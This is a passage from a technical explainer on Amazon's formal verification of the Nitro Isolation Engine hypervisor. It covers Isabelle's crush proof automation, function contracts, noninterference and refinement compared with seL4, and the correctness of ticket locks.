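3. At the end i = n, so s = n(n + 1)/2, which is the postcondition.

By induction, this covers all permitted values of n with only one check of the body. Amazon's rule for `for` loops has the same structure. Its invariant can refer to both the items already processed and those that remain.

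Finding the invariant takes some thought, because a condition can hold throughout the loop and still be too weak to serve as the invariant. In this loop, s ≤ 255 always holds, but it doesn't imply that s plus the next number is at most 255. According to a comment in Amazon's file, people nearly always have to supply the invariant, so the library leaves the loop rule out of the set that its automation applies by default. Users of Creusot, another verifier for Rust, should also annotate their loops, according to its documentation.

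A total-correctness proof must also show that the loop ends. A `for` loop over a finite list always does. For `while` loops, the design notes for Kani use a value that decreases with every iteration. Amazon's model instead gives each `while` loop a maximum number of iterations, after which the loop stops even if its condition is still true. Every `while` loop therefore terminates in the model, though a real Rust loop has no such limit. The postcondition must be strong enough to rule out a limit that is too small. With such a limit, the proof will fail if the postcondition requires the loop to have finished its work, but it may succeed if the postcondition requires only that some data structure is still well formed, even though the real loop would have kept going.

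### Proving each function once

Large programs consist of functions that call other functions, and the proofs can follow the same structure. To verify a call, the proof shows that part of the current memory satisfies the called function's precondition, then replaces the description of that part with the postcondition and keeps the rest as the frame. These steps don't use the called function's body.

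Amazon's tutorial demonstrates this with a function that rotates the contents of three references by calling the swap twice. Suppose the references a, b and c hold 1, 2 and 3:

1. Before the first call, memory satisfies a ↦ 1 ∗ b ↦ 2 ∗ c ↦ 3. The contract for swapping a and b applies to the first two parts, and c ↦ 3 is the frame. The result is a ↦ 2 ∗ b ↦ 1 ∗ c ↦ 3.
2. The second call swaps b and c, and now a ↦ 2 is the frame. The result is a ↦ 2 ∗ b ↦ 3 ∗ c ↦ 1.

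The tutorial also tries copying the swap's body into the caller. The proof succeeds, but it effectively proves the swap again at each call, which the tutorial describes as "neither scalable nor modular". This repetition grows quickly with depth. If there were a chain of ten functions above the swap, each calling the one below it twice, the proof of the top function would go through the swap 2^10 = 1,024 times, whereas contracts would require eleven proofs, one for each function including the swap.

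Contracts also reduce how much must be proved again when code changes. If a programmer rewrites the swap and it still meets the same contract, only the swap's own proof needs redoing. However, a caller's proof can rely only on what the contract states. If the swap's contract guaranteed only that both cells still exist afterwards, it would be true, but the proof of the rotation would fail.

### A virtual processor that asks to switch itself on

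Contracts for the real engine are much longer than these. Amazon Science has published one for PSCI_CPU_ON, the request in Arm's power-management interface that turns on a processor core. A guest's operating system normally uses it during startup to turn on its other virtual processors. The contract covers the erroneous case described earlier, in which a virtual processor asks to turn itself on and gets back only an error code, AlreadyOn.

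Amazon Science attributes the length of the formal version partly to the checks that come before this point in the code. Suppose the engine first checks that the target exists, then that the requested starting address is valid, and only then whether the target is already on. A contract stating that every request in which the caller targets itself returns AlreadyOn would be false, because a request with a bad address would return a different error. The precondition therefore has to require that each earlier check succeeded, expressed in terms of the engine's actual data structures.

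The other reason is the depth of the modelling. A function's footprint includes the memory it reads as well as the memory it changes. To check whether a virtual processor is on, code has to find the guest's record, then the processor's record, then the entry for its power state. The precondition needs an assertion about each, and the postcondition must repeat these assertions to show that the records and the entry have not changed, since the frame rule protects only memory outside the footprint. So a request that changes nothing can need almost as long a contract as one that changes a lot. The proof must even include the obvious fact that a processor has to be on to make a request, by linking which processor is running to what its record contains.

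A long precondition can also contain a contradiction by mistake, such as two overlapping assertions joined by ∗. No state then satisfies the precondition, so any code meets the contract. For an internal function, the team would find the mistake when trying to verify a caller, because the caller has to establish the precondition. But requests such as PSCI_CPU_ON come from guests, whose code nobody has verified, so the team has to show separately that the engine's real states satisfy the preconditions of these entry points. It can do this by induction, as in the toy engine.

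## How the crush tactics automate the proof

According to AWS Labs' tutorial *Crush_Examples*, even its four-line swap function needs dozens of elementary proof steps, and more complex proofs need hundreds or thousands. Most of these steps are bookkeeping, such as reordering a ↦ 5 ∗ (b ↦ 9 ∗ c ↦ 7) to put the assertion about c first, or checking that a number is below a limit. A person could do any of them, but at a minute each, 500 steps would take a working day, and the next change to the function could undo much of the work.

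Even trivial code can require many proof steps. One of the tutorial's stress tests sets 20 fields of a structure to zero, one after another, and returns the 21st. Each write leaves 20 other fields unchanged, so a person listing every unchanged field after each write would have to state 400 facts.

### A list of branches, tried in order

Amazon wrote a family of tactics called crush to automate the proof. A crush tactic has an ordered list of branches, each of which is a small procedure for one kind of proof step. One branch, for example, removes an assertion that appears on both sides of an entailment. (P entails Q if every state that satisfies P also satisfies Q.) The tactic tries the branches in order on the current goal until one succeeds. That branch simplifies the goal or splits it into several, and the tactic starts again from the top of the list. It stops when no branch can make progress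 on any remaining goal.

The same loop works through programs. If the goal concerns μRust code, one branch of the loop applies the weakest-precondition rule for the next construct. At a function call, crush can use the called function's contract if someone has proved it and added it to a list of known contracts. AWS Labs describe this as the usual style in their code base, so a proof about a new function rarely has to name the older results it depends on.

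AWS Labs write that crush is "never trying to be 'clever'". It is meant to do the obvious thing reliably and leave people to supply the rest, such as loop invariants and facts with some mathematical content. In another of the tutorial's examples, a function writes zero to each cell of a 20-cell array in turn. Crush steps through the 20 calls, but a separate short proof, using one of Isabelle's general-purpose tactics, establishes that these writes produce an array of zeros. AWS Labs could have put this argument inside the call to crush, but kept it out because otherwise crush would have had to carry many irrelevant assumptions and would have run much more slowly.

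Speed is also one reason the order of the branches matters. Isabelle's general simplifier can take seconds on a very complicated goal, so crush tries it only after faster branches have failed. The developers left out Isabelle's most powerful search tactics.

### A witness chosen too early

The order can also decide whether a proof succeeds. AWS Labs demonstrates this with two assertions, P and Q, that depend on a value x. Assume that P(x) entails Q(x) for every x. The goal is to prove that "some x satisfies P" entails "some x satisfies Q". On paper, the proof takes one line, because any x that satisfies P also satisfies Q.

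A proof that some x satisfies Q has to name a suitable x, called a witness. The right choice is often unclear at first, so crush puts in a placeholder, written ?x, and fills it in later. This placeholder, called a schematic variable in Isabelle, can stand only for something that was already available when the tactic introduced it.

In the tutorial's example, the premise "some x satisfies P" is hidden behind an abbreviation, `Some_Ex`. If the user supplies the definition of `Some_Ex` as an ordinary simplification rule, the proof goes wrong as follows:

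1. Only the general simplifier would expand `Some_Ex`, and it comes late in the list. The branch that introduces placeholders comes earlier, so the goal becomes "`Some_Ex` entails Q(?x)".
2. The cheaper branches can do no more, and the simplifier expands `Some_Ex`. The premise now provides a value x that satisfies P.
3. What remains is to show that P(x) entails Q(?x) for an arbitrary x. The obvious choice is ?x = x, but x appeared after the placeholder did, so Isabelle does not allow it. The proof is stuck.

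Without this restriction, people could prove false statements in Isabelle. In the earlier example, guest A owns frame 812 and guest B owns frame 813, so every guest owns some frame, but it does not follow that a single frame belongs to every guest. A proof of that would have to choose the frame before considering an arbitrary guest, and it would succeed only if the choice could change with the guest.

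One fix is to make crush expand `Some_Ex` in premises early, using a separate option for such rules. The value x is then available before crush introduces the placeholder, so the placeholder can depend on x, and setting it to x completes the proof. Alternatively, the user can run crush first with placeholders switched off, which forces it to expand the premise, and then again with them switched on.

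AWS Labs calls the example a bit artificial but says the pattern does come up in practice. The swap's contract already contains one part of the pattern, because it describes each cell's raw contents as well as its value. The postcondition requires only that some suitable raw contents exist, so proving it involves finding witnesses for them.

### An example with exactly eight steps

A larger example in the tutorial combines this problem with ordinary bookkeeping. It has a rule that applies only if a fact R is true: P(x) ∗ β entails Q(x) ∗ γ, for every x. The goal is to show that

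δ ∗ `Some_Ex` ∗ (α ∗ β) ∗ R entails α ∗ (some x satisfies Q) ∗ (γ ∗ δ).

The Greek letters stand for arbitrary assertions about memory. The argument is simple: α and δ appear on both sides, and the rule turns the remaining P(x) and β into Q(x) and γ. AWS Labs still consider it rather tedious to prove by hand. With early expansion switched on and the rule supplied, crush completes the proof, and its log lists the branch that succeeded at each step:

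| Step | Successful branch | What a branch of this kind does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancellation | Removes assertions that appear on both sides |
| 2 | Expanding premises | Replaces `Some_Ex` with its definition |
| 3 | Core entailment rules | Brings the entailment into a standard form |
| 4 | Placeholders | Introduces ?x for the unknown witness |
| 5 | Cancellation | As in step 1 |
| 6 | User's rules | Applies the rule about P and Q |
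| 7 | Basic simplification | Clears away simple logical conditions |
| 8 | Cancellation | As in step 1 |

The premise expands at step 2 and the placeholder appears at step 4, which is the order that the smaller example needed.

The tutorial also includes a timing profile of the same proof. The branches ran for just over a millisecond in total, and nearly half of that time went to failed attempts. Basic simplification, for instance, ran in all eight rounds and succeeded only in the seventh. Its failures hardly matter because it is so quick, but if a branch in the same place took a second to fail, the proof would take more than seven seconds, and a proof with 500 steps could take several minutes.

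### Controlling and debugging crush

Crush comes in three variants. One carries out a single step, one works on the current goal and everything that arises from it, and one works on all open goals. In the middle of a proof, AWS Labs recommends the variant that works on the current goal. A tactic that acts on every goal can change goals the author was not thinking about, which makes the proof harder to maintain.

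AWS Labs warns that crush rarely makes much progress when run without options. Users can add rules for a single call or for a whole project, and they can choose how early crush tries them. An engineer who keeps alternating between crush and the same small manual step can add that step to crush as a branch for the duration of the proof. Adding rules at the highest priority for a whole project is risky because it can slow down or break existing proofs.

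By default, crush splits a goal that assumes "A or B" and concludes "C and D" into four goals: C from A, D from A, C from B and D from B. Ten assumptions like "A or B" would produce 2^10 = 1,024 cases, and crush would have to repeat any shared reasoning in each one. It therefore does as much of the shared reasoning as it can before splitting. An option turns this kind of splitting off.

Another option makes crush split only on values that the μRust code itself branches on. In the tutorial's example, the code branches on whether an optional value x is present, while an assumption mentions another optional value, y. Splitting on both produces four goals, and splitting only on x produces two.

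When crush produces an unexpected result, an engineer has to find which of possibly hundreds of steps went wrong. One method is to limit the number of steps and use binary search. In the eight-step example, AWS Labs find that 10 steps are enough and 5 are not, then that 8 are enough and 7 are not. Binary search would find one step among 1,000 in about ten attempts. Engineers can also have crush record its history and step back through the intermediate goals, or run two versions of a call side by side until their results differ. AWS Labs advise against leaving step limits or backtracking in a finished proof, because the proof would then depend on the exact sequence of steps and may break when someone improves crush.

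### Half an hour for a quarter of a million lines

The laptop check mentioned in the background section covered 250,000 lines in half an hour, or about 140 lines a second. At the same rate, the current 330,000 lines would take about 40 minutes. The hardware is ordinary. In *Isabelle*, the proof assistant's home page, Nipkow, Paulson and colleagues recommend eight processor cores and 16 to 32 gigabytes of memory for large projects.

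Line count is a poor measure of the work involved, though, because many lines are definitions and specifications, while a single call to crush can set off hundreds of steps. The proof file contains only the call, so Isabelle repeats crush's search, including the failed attempts, every time it checks the file. The half-hour check is therefore evidence that the proof is valid and that crush is fast, especially since some of the goals were "truly gigantic" according to *Isabelle/HOL*. The half hour does not include the time people spent finding the right contracts and invariants.

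Checking the proofs quickly matters to Amazon mainly because the engine will change. Saidi promises to maintain the proofs as the company adds features. An engineer who changes a contract can learn within the hour which proofs now fail, though repairing them may take much longer.

### Sledgehammer and Verus as alternatives

Amazon used Verus, an automatic verifier, for the engine's locks and barriers. In a paper on Verus, Lattuada, Hance and colleagues observe that much successful verification of systems has needed "heroic developer effort", depended on specialised logics, or given up expressiveness for powerful automation. Amazon kept the full expressiveness of higher-order logic but had to build a program logic and its automation.

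Isabelle also has a general tool called sledgehammer, which selects library facts that look relevant to a goal, translates them into simpler logics and passes them to several automatic provers outside Isabelle. If one of them finds a proof, sledgehammer suggests a short command that reconstructs the proof inside Isabelle, and the user pastes the command into the file. This is useful for a self-contained fact about numbers or lists, when the user doesn't know which library theorem applies. It is less suitable for stepping through a function, where the goal is enormous and the proof takes hundreds of steps, each usually obvious. The Nitro team combined its own automation with Isabelle's built-in tools.

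With Verus, the programmer annotates the Rust code and leaves the proof to an automatic solver, so there are usually no tactics to call. In *Verus*, the paper that introduced the tool, Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2023) point out that Rust's type system also helps by checking how programs borrow memory. Safe Rust does not allow two mutable references to the same cell at the same time, so a Verus proof about swapping two mutable references does not need separation logic to rule out aliasing.

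The solver still needs guidance when a statement covers infinitely many cases. Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, verified a bitset, which stores a set of small numbers as individual bits. For the numbers 0 to 99, it needs two 64-bit words, and the number 5 is in the set if bit 5 of the first word is 1. The two words have 128 bits, so the last 28 are padding and must be zero. In Verus, this padding rule is a statement about every word and every bit position, and the solver cannot try them all. Crichton therefore marks the bit-testing expression as a trigger. When the solver finds such an expression, it applies the rule to that word and bit.

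A trigger that rarely matches can leave the solver without a necessary fact, while one that matches too often can produce so many facts that the solver runs out of time. Crush has a similar difficulty with witnesses. In both cases the automation has to choose a particular value from an unlimited range, and the user may have to understand how it chooses.

#### What happens when a proof fails

When crush gets stuck, it leaves the goals it could not prove. Some of these point to a bug, as the false condition 300 ≤ 255 did for the 8-bit addition. A leftover goal such as "P(x) entails Q(?x)" is harder to interpret because the theorem is true and only the order of steps is wrong. In a large proof, the goal may also be many pages long.

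A verifier like Verus reports which assertion or contract it could not establish, but shows much less of the solver's search. Programmers often add intermediate assertions until they find the first one that fails. In either Isabelle or Verus, a failed proof does not by itself show that the claim is false. Isabelle has separate tools that look for counterexamples, which can keep an engineer from working for days on a false theorem.

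#### What happens when the code changes

Because crush searches for a proof again at every check, its proofs can keep working after small edits to the code. If a programmer reversed the order of the two reads in the swap function, for example, the same one-line call would probably still succeed. The main danger is a change to the automation, because a new rule or a different order of branches can alter thousands of proofs at once. Changes to Isabelle can have a similar effect, so AWS Labs tells users of the library which release to install.

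Solver-based proofs can also adapt to edits without changes to the annotations, but they can be unpredictable. Solvers use heuristics to decide what to try next, so an irrelevant extra fact, or even a renamed variable, can turn a proof that took a second into one that runs out of time. Crush follows a fixed list, which makes it easier to find out why a proof broke. No direct comparison of the two on the same hypervisor code seems to exist, so it is hard to say which would be easier for Amazon to maintain.

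Proofs found with sledgehammer usually depend less on the external provers, because the finished file contains the reconstructed proof. They can still break if the goal changes or somebody renames a theorem they use, and then the user has to run the search again.

#### What each tool adds to the trusted base

Like any Isabelle tactic, crush adds nothing to the proof's trusted base. Sledgehammer doesn't either, because Isabelle checks the reconstructed proof instead of relying on the external prover's answer. But crush does have bugs. In the tutorial's proof about rotating three references, AWS Labs had to switch off one of Isabelle's standard rules by hand because it led to unusable placeholders, and they left a note that the problem still needed investigating.

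Verus users trust the translation from Rust into formulas, the solver and the parts of Rust's type checker that rule out aliasing. They may also have to trust specifications of library functions. For example, Crichton wanted to use Rust's built-in function for division with rounding up, but Verus's library had no specification for it. A user can supply one, but Verus assumes that the function satisfies it. However, Verus works directly on Rust source code, whereas Amazon's Isabelle proofs are about a μRust version of the code.

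Verifiers built in a proof assistant can also rely on such assumptions. *Corten* (2026) presents a Rust verifier in the proof assistant Rocq that, like Amazon's library, puts a separate layer of automation on top of a program logic. Its developers tested it on a memory allocator. They are still extending the soundness proof for their Rust rules to cover all the language constructs that the tool supports. Until they finish, a theorem about code that uses the remaining constructs depends on unproved rules, even though Rocq's kernel checks each step. Amazon's μRust rules do not have this gap because Isabelle has already checked them.

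Amazon uses several tools, and Isabelle's kernel cannot check a proof from Iris or Verus. Any property of the engine's locks that the main proof relies on must therefore be assumed or built into the model. As a result, the case for the engine as a whole depends on each tool being sound and on people having stated the locks' properties consistently across tools.

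## Proving that one guest learns nothing about another

Code that meets its specification can still leak data if the specification is insecure, as SeKVM's was at first. Suppose the contract for taking back a frame requires the engine to free the frame and remove every table entry leading to it, but sets no condition on the frame's contents. Suppose also that the contract for mapping a frame requires only that the engine make the new guest the owner and add the entry to that guest's table. When guest A shuts down, the engine takes back frame 812, and the hypervisor later gives it to guest B. The code can meet both contracts, and the toy engine's ownership rule still holds after every call, but guest B can read whatever guest A left in the frame.

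An engineer who notices the problem can add scrubbing to the contract, but data can also leak through registers, error codes or the choice of an identifier. A list of such requirements covers only the leaks somebody has thought of. Amazon therefore treats confidentiality and integrity separately from functional correctness and, according to Amazon Science, proves them with different techniques.

### Comparing two runs

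Confidentiality means that what guest B sees does not depend on guest A's private data. One run is not enough to check this. If guest B reads the number 5 from a new frame, the 5 may be left over from guest A, or it may be unrelated to guest A's data. To find out, one has to know what guest B would have read if guest A's data had been different. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026), a survey of machine-checked security proofs, classifies such conditions as hyperproperties, which constrain sets of runs, whereas a contract constrains each run separately.

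The standard condition is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in the 1980s. It starts with an observer. Whoever states the theorem defines the observer by listing the parts of the state that it can see, such as guest B's memory and registers. Two states s and t are indistinguishable, written s ~ t, if all of those parts are the same in both. The condition on each step of the system is then:

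*If s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t).*

Only one of the two states is real. The other is hypothetical, with different values in the parts that the observer can't see. If the step condition holds for every such pair, induction extends it to runs of any length:

1. Let the runs start in states s₀ and t₀ that differ only in hidden parts. Then s₀ ~ t₀.
2. Assume that the states are still indistinguishable after n steps, so that sₙ ~ tₙ. The next states are step(sₙ) and step(tₙ), and the step condition makes these indistinguishable too.
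3. The observer's view is therefore the same in both runs after any number of steps, and the observer never learns which starting state was the real one.

Goguen and Meseguer called this technique unwinding. With it, a team needs one proof for each kind of step, such as each hypercall, rather than one for every possible sequence of steps.

### Two registers and a branch

Amazon Science illustrates the idea with two simple machines, each with a public register that the observer can see and a private one that it can't. Call the machines M and N, and let both run this program:

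`if private == 1 { public = 1 }`

With some values filled in, the result is:

| Machine | Public before | Private before | Public after | Private after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machines are indistinguishable at the start because both public registers hold 0. Afterwards, one public register holds 0 and the other holds 1, so the step condition fails. The program never copies the private register, but an observer who knows the program and sees a 1 in the public register can conclude that the private register held 1.

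This leak reveals only whether the private value was 1. If the observer could choose a number k and make the program test `private >= k` instead, binary search would recover a 64-bit value in 64 runs. The program `public = private - private` reads the private value but still satisfies the step condition, because the result is always 0.

The step condition can also reject harmless programs if it is checked over all states. Suppose there is also a hidden scratch register, and one step of the program is `public = scratch`. The step fails because two indistinguishable states may have different scratch values. This rejection is correct if an earlier step copied the private register into scratch, but not if the program only ever stores 0 there. In the second case, the solution is to prove the invariant "scratch = 0" and check only the states that satisfy it. A functional correctness proof can supply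 such invariants. In 2013 a team led by Toby Murray proved an information-flow theorem for the seL4 kernel, and in that work Klein and colleagues report reusing the invariants from their earlier correctness proof.

### What a guest has to reveal

Like SeKVM's theorem, Amazon's has to allow for data that a guest releases on purpose. Suppose guest A writes the value 65 to a device that the hypervisor emulates. The processor traps the write, and the hypervisor needs the address and the value to emulate it. If the observer is the hypervisor, its view now depends on one of guest A's private registers, which plain noninterference forbids.

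Mulligan accordingly describes Amazon's confidentiality property as preserving indistinguishability "up-to permitted flows of declassified information out of a guest". Declassified information is information that the security policy allows out. One way to write such a theorem is to let release(s) stand for whatever the next step may reveal from state s, and to add a hypothesis:

*If s ~ t and release(s) = release(t), then step(s) ~ step(t).*

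In the example, release(s) consists of the address and the value of the write. If guest A writes 65 to the same address in two states but has different encryption keys in memory, the hypothesis is true, so the hypervisor must see the same thing in both. If guest A writes 65 in one state and 66 in the other, the hypothesis is false, and the theorem does not restrict what the hypervisor sees.

If release is defined too broadly, the theorem can guarantee very little. An Arm processor has 31 general-purpose registers, and the hypervisor needs only one of them to emulate this write. If release(s) included all 31, an engine that passed the other 30 to the hypervisor would satisfy the theorem, even if one of them held part of a key. If release(s) included the guest's whole memory, the theorem would protect almost nothing. Amazon's articles and conference abstracts do not list the permitted flows,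 so an outsider cannot judge from them how narrow the exceptions are.

### Integrity

Integrity concerns changes to a guest's data instead of what others can learn from it. In Amazon's version, operations on one guest leave the private state of every other guest unchanged. For two different guests g and h:

*If a step operates on g, then h's private state is the same after the step as before it.*

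Integrity is simpler than confidentiality because it involves only one run. Neither property implies the other. A hypercall that let guest B fill guest A's memory with zeros would violate guest A's integrity without revealing anything to guest B, while one that copied guest A's memory into guest B's would reveal all of guest A's data without changing it.

Integrity can still help prove confidentiality. Suppose guest A is running and guest B is the observer. Guest A may behave differently in the two runs because its private data differs, so the proof can't simply compare matching steps. But if nothing guest A does can change what guest B sees, then a step from s to s′ gives s ~ s′, and a step from t to t′ gives t ~ t′. Since s ~ t, it follows that s′ ~ t′. Barthe calls this kind of lemma "step-preserving" and the kind that compares matching steps "step-consistent". A typical proof uses both.

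Amazon describes integrity more narrowly to researchers than to customers. Saidi, writing for customers, says that no unauthorized entity can modify a guest's private data. The formal description for researchers covers only operations on *other* guests. If the hypervisor called the engine to perform an operation on guest A, and the engine corrupted guest A's registers, this would not violate integrity as Amazon has described it to researchers, because no other guest was involved. The functional contract for that hypercall has to rule out such corruption.

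### Tying the contracts to a simpler system

Checking the step condition directly on the engine's code would be laborious, because a proof would have to follow two runs at once through every lock, table lookup and write. Amazon instead wrote a high-level specification in which each hypercall is a single state transition. It then connected this specification to the separation-logic contracts by refinement, which means proving that the more abstract description allows every behaviour of the more concrete one.

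The toy engine can illustrate the usual pattern. Let an abstract state a consist of three mathematical functions, which give the owner of each frame, the frame behind each guest's pages, and the contents of each frame. Let Rep(a) be a separation-logic assertion that describes memory in which the engine's data structures represent a. The contract for a hypercall can then have this form:

- Precondition: Rep(a).
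- Postcondition: Rep(a′), for some a′ that the high-level specification allows as the next state after a.

If the hypervisor asks the engine to map guest A's page 8 to the free frame 900, then a′ is the same as a except that guest A owns frame 900 and its page 8 maps to that frame. The lock and the layout of the table appear in Rep and in the proof of the contract, but not in the abstract transition. When every hypercall has a contract like this, each sequence of real calls corresponds to a sequence of abstract transitions. The team can then prove confidentiality for the abstract transitions and apply the result to the code.

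Klein and colleagues estimate that their information-flow proof for seL4 took about a tenth of the effort because they worked with the abstract specification instead of the C code. The specification has 4,970 lines, compared with 8,830 lines of C.

### How refinement can lose a secret

Carrying a result over in this way is safe for ordinary properties. Under refinement, the code's behaviours are a subset of those the specification allows, so if no allowed behaviour breaks a rule, the code can't break it either. Noninterference is different because it compares behaviours with each other. Barthe warns that the classic notion of refinement, used to define compiler correctness, does not preserve security properties.

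The danger comes from nondeterminism, which means that the specification allows several outcomes and leaves the choice to the code. Suppose that a hypercall gives guest B an identifier for some new resource, and that the specification allows either 40 or 41. Guest A has a secret bit. Guest B may receive either number whatever the bit is, so the specification appears to reveal nothing. Now suppose that a programmer implements the choice like this:

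`40 + secret`

The code is a valid refinement because its result is always 40 or 41. Guest B can still recover the secret bit by subtracting 40. The specification allows either result whatever the bit is, but the code always returns 40 when the bit is 0 and 41 when it is 1.

Klein and colleagues avoid this with a stricter condition that covers every possible outcome: if s ~ t, and s can lead to s′ and t can lead to t′, then s′ ~ t′. The condition applies even when s and t are the same state. In the example, that one state can lead to the result 40 or the result 41, and guest B can tell these apart, so the specification fails before anyone writes the code. A specification that passes leaves choices open only where the observer can't see them. The condition then survives refinement, because any pair of outcomes that the code can produce is also a pair that the specification allows. (The observer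 must see the same things at both levels.)

Meeting the stricter condition meant changing seL4's original specification. It left many visible choices open, each a potential leak, often because the kernel made them using internal data that the specification omitted. The team had to rewrite those parts of the specification and then repair the proof of functional correctness, which took about 23 person-months, almost as long as the 26 they spent on the information-flow proof itself.

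Amazon's high-level specification is a transition relation, which can allow several outcomes from one state. Amazon Science says informally that indistinguishable states "must remain indistinguishable afterward". If the formal theorem requires this of every possible outcome, it gives the same protection as seL4's. The articles do not include the formal definition, so it is unclear whether the theorem requires this.

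### seL4's theorem and the configuration it demands

The seL4 theorem is a useful comparison because the team published both its formal statement and its conditions. The theorem applies to the kernel's C code on a single processor. The software on top of the kernel runs in partitions, and a policy determines which partitions may send information to which. The policy can let information go from partition 1 to partition 2 and from 2 to 3, but not directly from 1 to 3. A designer could use this to force all outgoing data through an encryption program in partition 2.

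The team proved that after each step, a partition's contents can depend only on its own previous contents, the state of the scheduler, and the contents of the running partition if the policy lets that partition send to it. This variant of noninterference, called nonleakage, hides what other partitions contain but not how many steps they have taken. Every partition may know the number of steps anyway, because the schedule is fixed in advance.

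The fixed schedule is one of several restrictions on how the system must be set up, and most of them would be hard to accept in a public cloud:

| | seL4's theorem (2013) | Nitro Isolation Engine (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | One | Up to 192 |
| Scheduling | Partitions take turns in a fixed order, with time slices of fixed length | The unverified hypervisor decides |
| Interrupts | Only the timer; drivers must keep checking their devices | Proofs about the virtual interrupt controller are still to come |
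| Devices that access memory directly | None allowed | Proofs about PCI device management are still to come |

seL4 also needs a restriction on deleting communication channels. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears. If two partitions hold references to the same object, a partition that gives up its own reference may be able to tell whether the other still has one. To prevent this, the setup code must keep a spare copy of every reference that crosses a partition boundary, in a place that no partition can reach. This channel surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years, and they found it only because the proof would not go through without the restriction.

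Sending a message was among the hardest parts to prove. The policy can allow information to pass from the sender to the receiver but not back. The kernel has to read the channel's state to deliver the message, so the team had to show that the sender sees the same result in every possible state, whether or not anyone is waiting.

The theorem does not cover timing channels, which the next section discusses, or any storage that the kernel never reads and the model omits. Klein and colleagues give the example of moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers. If the programmers forgot to clear these registers when switching partitions, one partition could leave data there for the next, and the proof might still succeed.

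Someone who builds a system on seL4 can use these restrictions as a checklist, since each is a hypothesis of the theorem or a stated assumption about the hardware. Amazon has so far published a list of unverified components, but the list doesn't include what the confidentiality theorem assumes about how those components behave.

### How much depends on the observer

Two choices of observer make the theorem worthless. If the observer sees nothing, all states are indistinguishable and every program passes. If the observer sees everything, two states s and t are indistinguishable (s ~ t) only when they are identical, and every deterministic program passes because it takes identical states to identical states. The observer has to see everything except the secrets, so somebody must decide exactly what counts as secret.

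Chong and colleagues write that guest state stays hidden from "an expansive definition of observer monitoring system actions". *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the outline of a tutorial at the programming-languages conference PLDI 2026, uses the more neutral phrase "a definition of an observer". A more expansive observer makes the theorem stronger as long as the secrets stay the same. Suppose two runs start from states that differ only in guest A's private memory. If the combined view of guest B and the hypervisor is the same throughout both runs, then guest B's view alone is too, so the broader theorem covers the narrower case.

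The theorem gets weaker if the observer's view expands to include some of guest A's own data. For example, if the observer can see guest A's stage-two table, the two states in each comparison must have the same table, so the theorem no longer rules out the engine revealing that table to anyone.

What the observer should be able to see also depends on which attacker a customer is worried about. If the attacker is a neighbouring guest, the observer should see what that guest sees. If the attacker has taken over the hypervisor, the observer should see everything the hypervisor can, including the results of hypercalls and the pattern of traps. In the slides, Wilson claims only that no unauthorized information flows between virtual machines, while Saidi's definition rules out reading by "any unauthorized entity", which would include a compromised hypervisor. The phrase "monitoring system actions"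 fits Saidi's broader definition better, but the phrase is too vague to confirm that reading.

Saidi says Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Reviewers checking confidentiality should start with the definitions of the observer, the private state and the permitted flows, which are probably a tiny fraction of the 330,000 lines.

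## What the proof assumes about processors, devices and timing

The observer in Amazon's confidentiality theorem sees parts of the state of a mathematical model of the machine, so the theorem cannot rule out a leak through anything the model omits. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, the verification rests partly on a specification of the Graviton5 processor's architecture. An architecture describes the registers, instructions, and address translation rules that programmers rely on. It mostly leaves open how the chip produces its results and how long each instruction takes.

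The proofs assume that the hardware is correct. That is a broad assumption, because a server can have up to 192 cores, devices that write to memory on their own, and caches that several guests may share. Saidi refers readers to Amazon's 2026 white paper on the engine for details.

### Two hypercalls at once

Amazon Science calls the single transitions of the high-level specification atomic, which means that nothing else can happen halfway through a hypercall. A real hypercall takes many instructions, and another core may be running a different one at the same time. Suppose the hypervisor asks the toy engine to give the free frame 900 to two guests at once:

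| Time | Core 1: map(A, 8, 900) | Core 2: map(B, 3, 900) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks whether frame 900 is free: yes | |
| 2 | | Checks whether frame 900 is free: yes |
| 3 | Records guest A as the owner | |
| 4 | | Records guest B as the owner |
| 5 | Writes 900 into guest A's table | |
| 6 | | Writes 900 into guest B's table |

Both guests can now read and write frame 900. Each core ran code that is correct when run alone, but the toy engine's proof covers only calls that run one after another.

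A lock prevents this if it protects the ownership records as well as the tables being changed. If core 1 acquires the lock before its check and releases it after its last write, core 2 has to wait and then finds that frame 900 belongs to guest A. If each core locked only the table it was about to change, the two calls would hold different locks and the same race could occur.

### How a ticket lock works

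Amazon's Iris and Verus proofs establish the correctness of the engine's ticket locks, mutexes and rendezvous barriers, Mulligan reports. A mutex is a lock that admits one core at a time. A ticket lock also admits cores in order of arrival, like the numbered tickets at a shop counter. It has two counters, `next` and `serving`, which both start at 0:

- To acquire the lock, a core takes the value of `next` as its ticket and adds 1 to `next`, all in one indivisible operation. It then waits until `serving` equals its ticket.
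- To release the lock, the core adds 1 to `serving`.

If three cores arrive in turn, they get tickets 0, 1 and 2. The core with ticket 0 enters immediately. When it leaves, `serving` becomes 1 and the next core enters.

The proof that only one core can hold the lock at a time uses the invariant that each ticket from `serving` to `next` − 1 belongs to exactly one core. Taking a ticket preserves the invariant because it adds a number that no other core has, and releasing the lock preserves it by retiring the lowest ticket. A core holds the lock only if its ticket equals `serving`, so two cores can't hold it at once. If reading `next` and adding 1 were separate operations, two cores could both read 5 and later hold the lock together.

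Real counters also eventually wrap around to zero. This is harmless if the counter has at least as many values as there are cores that might hold or wait for the lock. An 8-bit counter has 256 values, enough for 192 cores, but a 7-bit counter has only 128, so two cores could hold the same ticket.

A lock also needs a contract before other proofs can use it. In separation logic for concurrent programs, the contract ties the lock to an assertion I about some memory, such as the ownership records. A core that acquires the lock can assume I holds, and it must make I true again before releasing the lock. While it holds the lock, no other core may access that memory, so the core can break I temporarily and the proof can use the ordinary rules for sequential code.

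A rendezvous barrier makes every core wait until all of them have arrived. An engine could use one at startup to hold back the other cores while one core builds the tables. Reusable barriers are easy to get wrong because a fast core may arrive for the second round before a slow one has left the first, and the barrier may then count the fast core in the wrong round.

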